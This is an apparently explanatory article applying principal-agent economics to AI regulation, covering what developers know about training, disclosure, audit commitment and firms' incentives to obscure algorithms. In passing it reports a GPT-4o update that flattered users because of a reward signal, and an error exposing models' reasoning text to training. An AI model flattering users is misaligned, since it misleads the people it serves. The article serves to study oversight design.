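# Sharing Private Training Information with AI Auditors and Regulators When Training Effort Is Unobserved

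## What does a developer know about its training that a regulator does not?

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, trains general-purpose AI models that are close to the limit of current capabilities. Regulators want these companies to train their models carefully, but the training happens inside the company, so a regulator sees only the finished model and whatever the company publishes or must disclose by law. An outside auditor may see more, usually on terms the company has negotiated.

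Economists have long studied relationships in which one party depends on another's care but cannot observe it, as in insurance, employment and utility regulation. Their work bears on whether developers should have to share what they know about their own training, and on how regulators would use that information.

### From raw data to finished model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that over 100 experts helped prepare, describes how developers build a model in stages, starting with data. Developers gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then filter out harmful content and remove duplicates. The company knows which sources it used and what its filters let through. These choices matter for safety, since researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge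 about biological threats. Outsiders seldom learn the details. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that in a copyright suit over its Llama 2 model, Meta explained that it kept its mix of data secret "for competitive reasons".

Next, in pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually picks up the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company knows how much computing power ("compute") the run used, what went wrong, and which checks it skipped to save time. The compute figure matters legally because some rules apply only above a threshold of training compute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that, for models a company uses only internally, the regulator needs facts such as the compute figure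 to establish jurisdiction, but cannot demand them until it has done so.

Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge but few useful habits. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses and, after that, apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI describes using reward signals "from a variety of sources" at this stage (quoted in Willison, 2025). Only the company knows what each grader rewards and how it weights each signal.

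Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins more and more often. Users noticed but could not find out why. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward signal designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the signal tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to answers outside that personality. To work this out, OpenAI's staff compared outputs from inside the training process and searched the fine-tuning data, neither of which was available to outsiders. If the signal had favoured something dangerous, outsiders would likewise have seen the behaviour without being able to find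 its cause.

Developers also test a model before release, so they know the results, the tests they never ran and the warnings they overrode. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The public learned what had gone wrong because OpenAI chose to explain it after the failure was already plain. OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, that none of its pre-release tests tracked flattery, and that it had launched the update anyway because trial users liked it. According to the company's account, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, a new reward signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also weakened the main signal, which until then had held flattery in check.

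A developer does not know everything about its own training, and a duty to share covers only what it has made the effort to find out. OpenAI took months to find the source of the goblins. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic long missed an error that exposed its models' private reasoning text to the reward function.

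### What developers withhold, and their reasons

Bengio and colleagues list "information asymmetries" among the four main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Companies usually limit what they reveal about how they acquire and process training data in order to protect intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model. Bengio and colleagues accept these reasons as legitimate, but add that secrecy can also conceal bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed work. Commercial considerations also make it hard for companies to share details of their development processes and risk assessments.

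An outsider who distrusts a developer's results cannot check them by repeating the training, as one could repeat an experiment in many sciences. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and according to the same survey, the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they offer the public.

Developers seem to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored several companies for the first time.

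Cen and colleagues, who studied court disputes over automated systems, count seven things that developers have and their challengers lack: the model, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, compute and infrastructure. Documentation, meaning the record of design decisions, is the most useful of these and the hardest to get, because outsiders can hardly infer it from the model's behaviour and companies therefore guard it closely. A regulator that received all the files might still lack the expertise, compute and infrastructure to make sense of them.

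### Hidden effort and hidden information

Economists call the party that delegates a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*. A homeowner who hires a builder is a principal, and the builder is the agent. In AI oversight the principal is the regulator, or the public for which it acts, and the agent is the developer. (Some writers use the same vocabulary differently. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats the AI system itself as the agent.)

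*Moral hazard* is the temptation to take too little care when care takes effort or money and others cannot observe it. In the standard example, a driver with full car insurance has less reason to be careful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the problem to conflicting interests and actions that nobody can perfectly observe. Both conditions hold for AI training. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and many of the possible harms fall on third parties.

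*Hidden information* is something the agent knows and the principal does not, and it doesn't depend on what the agent does next. For example, someone selling a used car knows whether the gearbox slips, and how hard they work on the day of the sale doesn't change that.

A regulated company can have both advantages at once, and a model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole shows how they get tangled. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) gives a simplified version. A firm produces a public good at cost

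$$C = \beta - e,$$

where $\beta$ measures how expensive the job inherently is for this firm and $e$ is the effort its manager puts into cutting costs. The regulator observes $C$ but neither $\beta$ nor $e$. Suppose the cost comes to 100. The firm may have faced a hard job ($\beta = 130$) and worked at it ($e = 30$), or it may have had an easy one ($\beta = 105$) and coasted ($e = 5$). The regulator cannot tell, and its ignorance is expensive. A contract strong enough to draw full effort from every firm would overpay the firms with easy jobs, since they could always claim to have hard ones. So the regulator's best contract accepts less than ideal effort from every type of firm except the most efficient.

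In the AI case, $C$ stands for the faults left in a finished model, $\beta$ for the inherent danger of the training run, and $e$ for the care the developer took. A model with few faults could come from a careful developer or from a training run with little inherent danger.

The regulator can know $\beta$, how dangerous the run was, without knowing $e$, how much care went into it. In the simple formula, it could find $e$ by subtraction, but nobody observes the faults of an AI model the way an accountant observes costs. Harms may be delayed, spread thinly over many people, or hard to trace to a design choice, and a careless developer can be lucky and go years without an incident. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), a formal treatment, therefore separates hidden information from hidden action. Partial verification changes what an agent can get away with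 reporting, but the hidden action problem remains. In one of the paper's benchmark cases, the principal knows everything about the agent's situation but cannot observe its actions, and so still has to motivate the work.

### Three kinds of information

The information a developer could share falls into three kinds, according to what a regulator learns from it. This grouping is a simplification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many sources that auditors might ask for, and most of the records in the table come from that list.

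| Kind | Typical records | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Information about risk | Results of capability and safety tests, incident reports, summaries of training data | How dangerous or error-prone the training run is |
| Evidence of care | Training run records, decision logs, approval emails, staff time spent on checks | How much effort the developer made |
| Information about inspectability | Saved versions of the model from during training, readable reasoning text, details of what the company logs | How easily an outsider could find a fault |

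A single document can belong in more than one row. For example, the score in a test report is information about risk, and the hours staff spent on the test are evidence of care. Whether the company kept the prompts and outputs so that someone else can rerun the test affects inspectability.

The kind of information matters because only evidence of care addresses the cause of moral hazard. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that if an insurer could see every careless act, it could cover accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness. A regulator with a complete and checkable record of training effort could likewise penalise carelessness directly and spare careful developers who had bad luck. Developers would then gain nothing from being careless, so there would be no moral hazard.

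No real record is complete, but a partial one still helps. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed separately in 1979 that the best contract ties rewards to every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. But Holmström's later work with Paul Milgrom showed that when some parts of a job are easier to measure than others, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect creativity. Similarly, a developer whose penalties depended on the number of safety checks it logged would have good reason to log many checks that take little effort.

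Information about risk and information about inspectability affect the developer's effort less directly. If a regulator learns that one training run is unusually dangerous, it can audit that run more heavily. If it learns that one company's models are easy to inspect, it knows where an hour of auditing is most likely to find a fault. Neither fact shows whether the developer was careful. Sharing them changes the developer's effort only if the developer expects the regulator to act differently as a result, so the value of sharing depends on what the regulator does with the information.

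### Audits, verifiable information and commitment

An *audit* is an outside check on a developer's models, records or practices. It costs money and can miss things. Brundage and colleagues' standard for frontier AI audits requires independent experts to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public material.

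Information is *verifiable* if the recipient can check that it is true. A company's bare statement that it tested a model thoroughly is not verifiable, but a complete log of the tests may be. LaCroix notes that two parties may both observe an action that a court or regulator still cannot verify.

Cen and colleagues describe a case from criminal justice that shows how a description can mislead by omission, even if it says nothing false. FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence, excluded certain weakly informative parts of the genome from its calculations. Neither the program's documentation nor its published method revealed this. An audit of the source code did, and the code was available only because a court had ordered its disclosure. The exclusion later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

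*Commitment* is the regulator's ability to fix its audit and penalty rule in advance and keep to it later, even when it would rather not. Regulators often lack this ability. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a firm that could invest in technology that lowers its costs. Once the firm has invested, the regulator is tempted to pay it less and keep the savings for the public. The firm expects this and does not invest. Periodic reviews, contracts that cannot cover every eventuality and changes of government make a regulator's promises hard to keep. Laffont and Tirole studied an intermediate case, in which the regulator cannot break a long-term contract on its own but cannot rule out renegotiating it if the firm agrees.

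An AI regulator faces the same temptation with information that a developer discloses. It may sincerely promise that being open about weak points will not lead to heavier audits, but once it knows what they are, it has good reason to audit them first.

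## When does sharing that information help the regulator, and when does it hurt?

Sharing helps the regulator if it can commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. With that commitment, free information never hurts the regulator and usually helps. Without it, the information may leave the regulator worse off than knowing nothing, because developers anticipate how it will be used and adjust their level of care.

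### The informativeness principle

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when a principal should use imperfect evidence about an agent's work. In his model, the two sides agree in advance how the agent's pay will depend on what both can observe. The agent then chooses how hard to work, and effort and luck together determine the outcome. The agent dislikes risk; otherwise, the principal could make it bear the whole outcome, and the moral hazard would disappear. Pay has to vary with the outcome to reward effort, but this also exposes the agent to luck.

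His running example is a repairman whose care determines how long a machine tends to run. If the owner observes only the running time, then in one numerical version the best contract gets half the effort the owner could have demanded by watching him work. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't maintain, and the owner can find out which part failed. For the same running time, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control. Less of his pay then depends on luck, so the owner can get the same effort for less money.

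To state the general result, write $x$ for the outcome, $y$ for the extra signal, $a$ for effort and $f(x,y;a)$ for the probability density of observing $x$ and $y$ when effort is $a$. The signal is worthless if and only if

$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x;a)$$

for some functions $g$ and $h$. When the density splits this way, someone who already knows $x$ learns nothing more about effort from $y$. When it does not, some contract that uses $y$ leaves both sides strictly better off. This is the *informativeness principle*. The best payment $s$ satisfies

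$$\frac{G'(x-s)}{U'(s)} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x,y;a)}{f(x,y;a)},$$

where $G$ and $U$ are the principal's and the agent's utility from money, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are constants with $\mu$ above zero, and $f_a$ is the change in $f$ as effort rises. If extra effort would have made the observed result more likely, the last term is positive and the agent gets more than it would if the contract only shared risk. If extra effort would have made the result less likely, the agent gets less.

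Even a very noisy signal has some value, because tying a tiny part of the agent's pay to it sharpens the incentive while adding almost no risk. A signal can be useful even if the agent can't influence it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* gives the example of a manager whose work affects only her own firm's share price. Other firms' share prices can still help to separate the effect of her work from market luck.

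Holmström wrote about employment and insurance, so applying the principle to AI is a fairly direct extrapolation. Let $x$ be a model's record of incidents and $y$ the developer's training log. The log is worth having if careful and careless developers with the same incident record would tend to have different logs. Holmström shows that the principle still holds, except in freak cases, when the agent learns something private about the task before choosing its effort, such as how hard a training run will be. He also describes cheaper ways to use a signal, such as checking only after a bad outcome or checking at random.

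The principle does not show how much a signal is worth, and it may be worth very little. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, add that a signal helps only if it bears on the shortcut the agent is tempted to take. They imagine an employee who can work on a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a fanciful project of his own. His hours in the office would reveal shirking, but they are useless if he is tempted by the fanciful project instead. A log of staff hours spent on safety checks could be useless for the same reason.

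Chaigneau and colleagues also explain why information cannot hurt a principal who commits to a contract. Let $C^{ns}$ be the lowest cost of getting a given level of effort with a contract that ignores the signal, and $C^{s}$ the lowest cost when the contract may use it. The principal can still use the contract that ignores the signal, so $C^{s} \le C^{ns}$. A regulator that starts receiving disclosures can likewise announce the audit and penalty rule it would have used without them. If developers believe the announcement, they face the same incentives as before and take the same care, so the regulator is no worse off under the old rule and will replace it only with a better one.

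The argument holds only if developers believe the announcement. A regulator that cannot commit in advance will act on a disclosure whenever doing so looks worthwhile at the time. By then training is over, and the developer can no longer change how much care went into it.

### A worked example

The informativeness principle applies to evidence of care. Information about risk may reveal nothing about effort, and in his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) advises leaving signals that are uninformative about effort out of the agent's contract. A regulator can still use information about risk to target its audits. The following example, which uses made-up numbers and isn't based on a published model, shows how this targeting can help or hurt the regulator.

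A developer chooses whether to train a model carefully. Care costs the developer 10 and cuts the chance of a flaw from 50% to 10%. The regulator cannot observe care, but it can pay 5 for an audit that finds an existing flaw half the time. If the audit finds a flaw, the developer fixes it and pays a fine of 100. An undetected flaw causes harm of 200 if the training run is high-stakes and 16 if it is low-stakes. Half of all runs are high-stakes, and only the developer knows which kind its run is. Disclosure means that the developer must truthfully tell the regulator which kind it is before the regulator decides whether to audit.

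The regulator wants to keep the sum of harm and audit costs low. It does not count fines as income, and it ignores the developer's cost of taking care. The developer considers only its own costs, because the harm falls on other people.

Start with the developer, and let $q$ be the chance of an audit. Its expected costs are

$$\text{careful: } 10 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 100\,q = 10 + 5q, \qquad \text{careless: } 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 100\,q = 25q.$$

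Care is the cheaper choice once $q$ reaches one half. (At exactly one half the two cost the same, and the developer is assumed to take care.)

**Without disclosure**, the regulator expects a flaw to cause an average harm of $(200+16)/2 = 108$. Even if the developer is careful, the expected harm per run is $0.1 \times 108 = 10.8$. An audit prevents half of that, 5.4, and costs 5, so the regulator audits every run. Developers expect this and take care. The regulator's loss is $5 + 5.4 = 10.4$ per run, averaging 15 on high-stakes runs and 5.8 on low-stakes ones. Committing to an audit rate in advance would not help, since the regulator already wants to audit every run. If it committed to auditing only half the runs, the minimum needed to keep developers careful, its loss would rise to 10.6.

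**With disclosure but no commitment**, only the outcome on low-stakes runs changes. On a high-stakes run, expected harm is 20 when the developer takes care. An audit costs 5 and prevents 10, so the loss is still $5 + 10 = 15$. On a low-stakes run, expected harm is only $0.5 \times 16 = 8$ even if the developer has been careless, and an audit would cost 5 and prevent 4. The regulator therefore doesn't audit these runs, and developers, knowing this, stop taking care. The loss on a low-stakes run is 8, and the average over all runs is $(15 + 8)/2 = 11.5$.

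**With disclosure and commitment**, the regulator still audits every high-stakes run and promises to audit each low-stakes run with probability one half, which is just enough to keep developers careful. On a low-stakes run, the expected audit cost is $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ and the expected harm is $1.6 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$, for a loss of 3.7. Averaging this with the loss of 15 on a high-stakes run gives $(15 + 3.7)/2 = 9.35$.

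| Regulator's expected loss per run | Cannot commit | Can commit |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Disclosure | 11.5 | 9.35 |

All the differences come from the low-stakes runs. Once the developer has taken care on such a run, the audit itself is a waste, because the regulator pays 5 to prevent harm of 0.8. The benefit is that the developer takes care because it expects an audit. A regulator that cannot tell low-stakes runs from the others audits them anyway, but one that can tell needs a binding promise to keep auditing them.

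The size of the low-stakes harm decides which way disclosure cuts. Call that harm $L$. Without disclosure, the regulator loses $5 + 0.05L$ on each low-stakes run. With disclosure and no commitment, three things can happen:

- If $L$ is below 20, the regulator never audits low-stakes runs, developers are careless, and the loss is $0.5L$. This exceeds $5 + 0.05L$ once $L$ passes about 11. Below that point disclosure helps, because it only saves a wasteful audit.
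- If $L$ is between 20 and 100, an audit is worthwhile when the developer has been careless but not when it has been careful. Neither side can then settle on a predictable choice. The regulator audits half the low-stakes runs, and developers are careless just often enough to leave it indifferent between auditing and not auditing. That requires the chance of a flaw to be $10/L$, so the loss is always 10, which is more than $5 + 0.05L$.
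- If $L$ is above 100, the regulator audits even careful low-stakes runs, and disclosure changes nothing.

| Low-stakes harm | No disclosure | Disclosure, no commitment | Disclosure, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 9.35 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 11.25 | 12.5 | 10.63 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Disclosure thus backfires for runs in the middle of the range, where carelessness does noticeable damage but auditing a careful developer isn't worth the cost. The worst case is a low-stakes harm of 20, where disclosure without commitment raises the average loss by 2, about a fifth.

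This result depends heavily on what the regulator counts as a loss. When $L$ is 16, care prevents 6.4 of expected harm but costs the developer 10, so a regulator that gave the developer's costs equal weight would prefer low-stakes developers to take less care. With those costs included, disclosure without commitment does damage only when $L$ is between 50 and 100, and then by at most about 0.2 per run. The case against disclosure is therefore much stronger for a regulator that counts only public harm and its own spending than for one that also counts the industry's costs.

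Committing to a rule in advance protects a regulator from its own later temptations, but the rule can still be a bad one. In the formal model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety with strict penalties. If the minimum is low and applies only to the companies that adapt a general-purpose model to particular uses, the final products can be less safe than with no rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) works out which rules a regulator can put into effect when developers know more than the regulator does.

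### Other ways better information can backfire

Economists have found several other ways a principal can lose by learning more. The models below are about employees, experts and polluting firms, so their applications to AI training are extrapolations.

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) is the paper closest to the worked example. It shows that when information about an agent's performance is easier to get, the principal can find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens the agent's incentives. The two sides can renegotiate, and better information makes a promise not to renegotiate less credible. Imagine an employer who threatens to dismiss any manager whose project fails. She will carry out the threat if she sees only the failure. But if she can easily look into the causes, she will sometimes find that an able manager had bad luck, and she will want to keep him. Managers foresee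 this and work less hard. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) shows that the principal can gain from having less information even without hidden effort, because cutting the flow of information strengthens the agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

An AI regulator might similarly threaten to suspend any model that causes a serious incident. If the developer's files then suggest that the run was unusually difficult and the company is otherwise competent, the regulator will be reluctant to keep a useful product off the market. Developers who expect such leniency have less to fear from an incident. But the files weaken the threat only when they explain the incident by something other than effort. If they reliably show how much care the developer took, they strengthen it. The employer in the illustration can also hire someone else, whereas only a few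 companies can train frontier models, so a threat to shut one out may not be credible whatever the regulator knows.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between observing an agent's actions and observing their consequences. His agent is an expert who wants a reputation for ability and whose pay cannot depend on results. In his numerical example, the world is in state 1 or state 0 with equal probability, and the expert has to choose the matching action. An able expert always recognises state 1 but guesses in state 0, while an expert without ability guesses in both. The expert does not know which type he is, but he receives a private signal about the state. He is able with probability 3/5 if the signal points to state 1, and with probability 1/3 if it points to state 0.

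If the principal sees only whether the choice was right, the expert does best by following his signal, and he is right 5/8 of the time. If she also sees which action he chose, an expert whose signal points to state 0 prefers action 1, because that is what an able expert would more often choose. Every expert then chooses the same action, which is right half the time, and the principal learns nothing about who is able. She would have done better to promise in advance not to look at the action. But once the expert has acted, she always wants to look, and Prat shows that this temptation is strongest where expecting to be watched does the most damage.

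The problem disappears if the two signals are less lopsided. In the same example, it disappears if an able expert in state 0 gets the wrong signal no more than a quarter of the time. Prat cites one piece of evidence, a 1992 comparison of American investment funds by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues. Pension funds, whose clients question managers about their strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. That fits the theory, although the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

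An AI company's safety team makes many judgements of this kind, such as which dangers to test for. If a regulator reads the list of tests, the team may run the well-known ones expected of a competent team and drop unusual ones that its own observations suggest. Prat also finds that watching decisions does less damage when their consequences are easy to observe. AI's harms are often hard to observe, so the damage is likely to be greater for AI. Delaying disclosure can help. Sweden, for example, releases the working papers behind a public decision only after officials have implemented it.

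Prat's model leaves out much of what matters in AI regulation. His expert does not choose how hard to work and faces no fines, and his principal wants to identify able experts, which is not a regulator's main purpose. Prat notes that his result holds only when contracts cannot depend fully on what the principal observes. If a regulator can base penalties on training records, the informativeness principle applies and favours disclosure. Conformity seems more likely to be a problem when the records affect only a company's public reputation.

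What a principal privately knows about itself can also hurt it. In *Informed principal, moral hazard, and the value of a more informative technology*, Chade and Silvers (2002) consider a principal who privately knows how well outcomes reveal effort. They find that a principal whose outcomes reveal more can earn less than one whose outcomes reveal less. The agent does not know which kind of principal it faces and has to judge from the contract. Silvers (2006), in *The Value of Information in an Agency Model with Moral Hazard*, explains that the better-placed principal must distort its contract until the other kind would not want to copy it, and that this distortion costs money. In his numerical example, two successive improvements in the principal's knowledge of its own situation raise its expected wage bill from 2,774.92 to 2,777.02 and then to 2,791.95, a total increase of about 0.6%.

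A regulator could be in this position if it knew how good its audits were and developers had to guess from its audit rule. But when a developer discloses information, both sides usually know it, because the developer knows what it handed over. Silvers cites an earlier result by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart that in this case more revealing outcomes make the principal better off. The problem could return if a regulator compared files from several developers and learned something that none of them knew. The models also differ from regulation because the agent can turn down the contract, whereas a regulator imposes its rules, although a developer can sometimes leave the market. The effect of timing does seem to carry over. Silvers finds that the information has positive value when the two sides sign the contract before the principal receives it, so a regulator would do well to commit to its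 rule before it opens the files.

### How a regulator can bind itself

A regulator may be able to keep some promises and not others. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, works out which promises matter most in a model of pollution control. Only the firm knows the strictest pollution limit it could accept. The regulator sets the limit and can pay for an inspection that perfectly reveals what the firm knows. Neither pays the other, and the firm can shut down if it dislikes the limit.

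A regulator that can commit to its whole policy in advance gives the cleanest firms a common limit without inspection and refuses to accommodate the dirtiest. It inspects the firms in between at random. If an inspection shows that a firm told the truth, the regulator rewards it with a looser limit than it would have had without the inspection. That reward is hard to promise credibly, because after the inspection the regulator knows that the firm could manage with a stricter limit.

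A regulator that can commit to limits but not to inspections does as well, in the best equilibrium, as it would under the best plan that inspects each type of firm either always or never. It does this by promising that if it fails to inspect a firm that has asked for an inspection, it will impose a limit so strict that the firm would close. Skipping the inspection would then gain the regulator nothing, so it inspects. A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better and sometimes worse, because it will still choose whatever limit suits it afterwards. If inspections are cheap enough, a duty to inspect any firm that asks is also enough to match the best always-or-never plan.

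The model has no fines and no hidden effort, since the firm's technology is fixed. It also assumes that inspections never miss, which isn't true of AI audits. Its results describe the equilibrium that is best for the regulator, which the regulator and the firm may not reach. Even so, the distinction between random and all-or-nothing inspection matters in the worked example. If the regulator there can only promise to audit every low-stakes run or none, it does best by auditing them all, and its average loss is 10.4, the same as without disclosure. The improvement to 9.35 depends entirely on a credible promise to audit at random.

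The self-made trap has a plausible counterpart in AI. If the law barred a developer from releasing a frontier model until an audit was complete, a regulator that skipped the audit would keep a useful product from the public. The trap would work only if the regulator cared about the benefits of release.

The most obvious source of commitment is a statute. A legislature can order audits that the regulator would later prefer to skip, and the courts can enforce the order. Ahmadzadeh notes that enforcement requires clear terms and an impartial court, and that departures from a random policy are especially hard to prove. A regulator that skips an audit can always claim that the random draw didn't select that firm. The regulator also needs enough money to carry out the audits. The US Environmental Protection Agency has binding emission standards under the Clean Air Act, but it cannot credibly promise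 to audit a fixed share of firms, because Congress sets its enforcement budget each year and priorities shift between administrations.

Binding audits can also fail if the consequences are not binding. In the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, accredited outside auditors had to verify each installation's emissions. Governments under pressure from industry then issued far too many emission allowances, and the price of carbon fell almost to zero. An AI law that guaranteed audits but left every penalty to the regulator's discretion would have the same weakness.

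A law can set a *fixed audit schedule*, which makes a missed audit easy to spot. But a developer that knows in advance which of its runs the regulator will audit can neglect the others. Suppose the regulator in the example publishes a list of every second low-stakes run and audits exactly those. Developers take care on the listed runs, where the loss is 5.8, and are careless on the rest, where it is 8. The average loss over all runs is 10.95, which is worse than with no disclosure. The schedule should therefore fix only the audit rate, and a public lottery held after training ends should select the runs. Developers could not predict the draw, and anyone could check whether the regulator had followed it.

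With *delegation*, the regulator hands the audits to a body with different incentives. In the example, an auditor that kept the fines would have reason to audit even careful low-stakes runs, because its expected income of 5 from fines plus the 0.8 of harm prevented exceeds the audit's cost of 5. It would also have reason to treat trivial faults as serious ones. A milder version keeps the audits within the agency but doesn't let the staff who read the disclosures choose whom to audit. This would also guard against regulatory opportunism, where the regulator uses disclosures to audit more heavily those developers who made themselves easy to inspect. Either arrangement brings the example's loss back to 10.4, because the auditors again treat every run alike, but it gives up the gain from targeting audits.

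Reputation can support promises that no court would enforce. Holmström observes that companies judge their managers on information that no contract mentions, and that concern for their standing in the labour market keeps the companies from abusing it. In the example, a regulator that skips one promised audit of a careful low-stakes run saves 4.2, which is the audit's cost of 5 minus the 0.8 of harm it would have prevented. If developers then stop believing the regulator's promises, its average loss per run rises from 9.35 to 11.5, and after two more runs the extra 2.15 per run exceeds the saving.

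For this to work, developers must be able to tell when the regulator skips an audit, and the regulator must expect to keep dealing with them indefinitely. Ahmadzadeh adds that reputation is more likely to hold when a regulator deals with many firms, at once or in succession, and that economic shocks can undermine it. Frontier AI has few developers, and many of the agencies that oversee them are new.

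## What happens when developers must disclose how inspectable their models are?

In the worked example, the developer disclosed how much harm a flaw would do, which it could not change. But a developer largely chooses how inspectable its models are, for example by keeping detailed or sparse training logs. If disclosing inspectability brings more audits, the developer may make its models harder to inspect.

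*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) formally models this choice. The journal version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), keeps the main conclusions. Lambin and Raizonville had in mind firms that use algorithms for tasks such as setting prices or granting loans, so applying the model to frontier training is an extrapolation.

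### The model

A firm runs an algorithm that earns a fixed revenue but may harm society ("misconduct"). A regulator can audit the firm before large-scale deployment.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | Explainability: how far people can identify misconduct by the algorithm. The firm chooses it. |
| $p$ | Compliance: the probability that there is no misconduct. The firm chooses it and the regulator never sees it. |
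| $m$ | Audit frequency: the probability that the regulator audits the firm. |
| $\eta(x)$ | Audit efficacy: the probability that an audit finds misconduct if there is any. |
| $F$ | The fine for misconduct that an audit finds. |
| $K$ | The harm from misconduct that nobody finds. |

In AI training, $p$ corresponds to the developer's hidden care and $x$ to inspectability. The firm minimises

$$C(x) + \Psi(x,p) + (1-p)\,m\,\eta(x)\,F.$$

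$C(x)$ is the cost of moving explainability, $x$, in either direction from $x_0$, the level the firm would choose without regulation. A firm that raises $x$ above $x_0$ is investing in explainability, and one that lowers it below $x_0$ is *obfuscating*. $\Psi$ is the cost of compliance, which rises with $p$. It falls with $x$ because a firm that understands its own algorithm can find and fix faults more cheaply. The last term is the expected fine.

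The regulator minimises the expected harm plus the cost of auditing, $\gamma(m)$:

$$(1 - m\,\eta(x))\,(1-p)\,K + \gamma(m).$$

Like the regulator in the worked example, it ignores the firm's costs and cannot commit to an audit rate in advance.

### If explainability stays private

Suppose the regulator cannot see $x$ before it audits. It then has to choose one audit rate whatever the firm has done, and the two sides in effect choose at the same time, each correctly anticipating the other. Writing subscripts for rates of change, the outcome satisfies

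$$C'(x) = -\Psi_x - (1-p)\,m\,\eta'(x)\,F,$$
$$\Psi_p = m\,\eta(x)\,F, \qquad \gamma_m = (1-p)\,\eta(x)\,K.$$

Under the condition for $x$, the firm adds explainability until the cost of a little more equals the saving on compliance minus the extra fines it expects from better audits. The firm increases its care until the cost of a little more equals the fines this would avoid. The regulator increases auditing until the cost of a little more equals the harm this would prevent.

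Explainability therefore helps both the firm and its auditor, and the firm wants only the help to itself. Proposition 1 states that the firm invests in explainability if and only if

$$(1-p)\,\frac{\eta'(x)}{\eta(x)}\cdot\frac{\Psi_p}{-\Psi_x} < 1.$$

This holds when explainability makes compliance much cheaper but improves audits only a little. Otherwise the firm obfuscates. In the extreme case where audits of the unaltered algorithm find nothing ($\eta(x_0)=0$), the regulator doesn't audit, and the firm neither complies nor invests in explainability (Proposition 2). Lambin and Raizonville think regulators facing today's black-box algorithms are in this position.

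### If the firm must disclose it

With mandatory disclosure, the regulator sees $x$ before it decides how often to audit, and the firm knows this when it chooses $x$. The conditions for care and audits keep the same form, but both now depend on $x$. The condition for explainability becomes

$$C'(x) = -\Psi_x - (1-p)\,F\,\big(\eta'(x)\,m + \eta(x)\,m'(x)\big).$$

The only addition is $m'(x)$, the change in the audit rate when a firm is more explainable. If more explainable firms face fewer audits, disclosure gives the firm a reason to raise $x$. If they face more audits, it gives the firm a reason to lower $x$. The sign depends on

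$$m'(x) = \frac{K\,\eta\,\Psi_{xp} + K\,\eta'\,\big((1-p)\,\Psi_{pp} - m\,\eta F\big)}{K F \eta^2 + \gamma_{mm}\Psi_{pp}},$$

in which the denominator is always positive. Two forces compete in the numerator:

- **Signalling.** $\Psi_{xp}$ is negative because explainability makes extra care cheaper. A regulator that sees an explainable algorithm expects more care and audits less.
- **Regulatory opportunism.** $(1-p)\Psi_{pp}$ is positive. An audit is more likely to succeed on an explainable algorithm, so the regulator wants to audit it more. The term $m\eta F$ partly offsets this, since effective audits frighten the firm into taking care and leave less to find.

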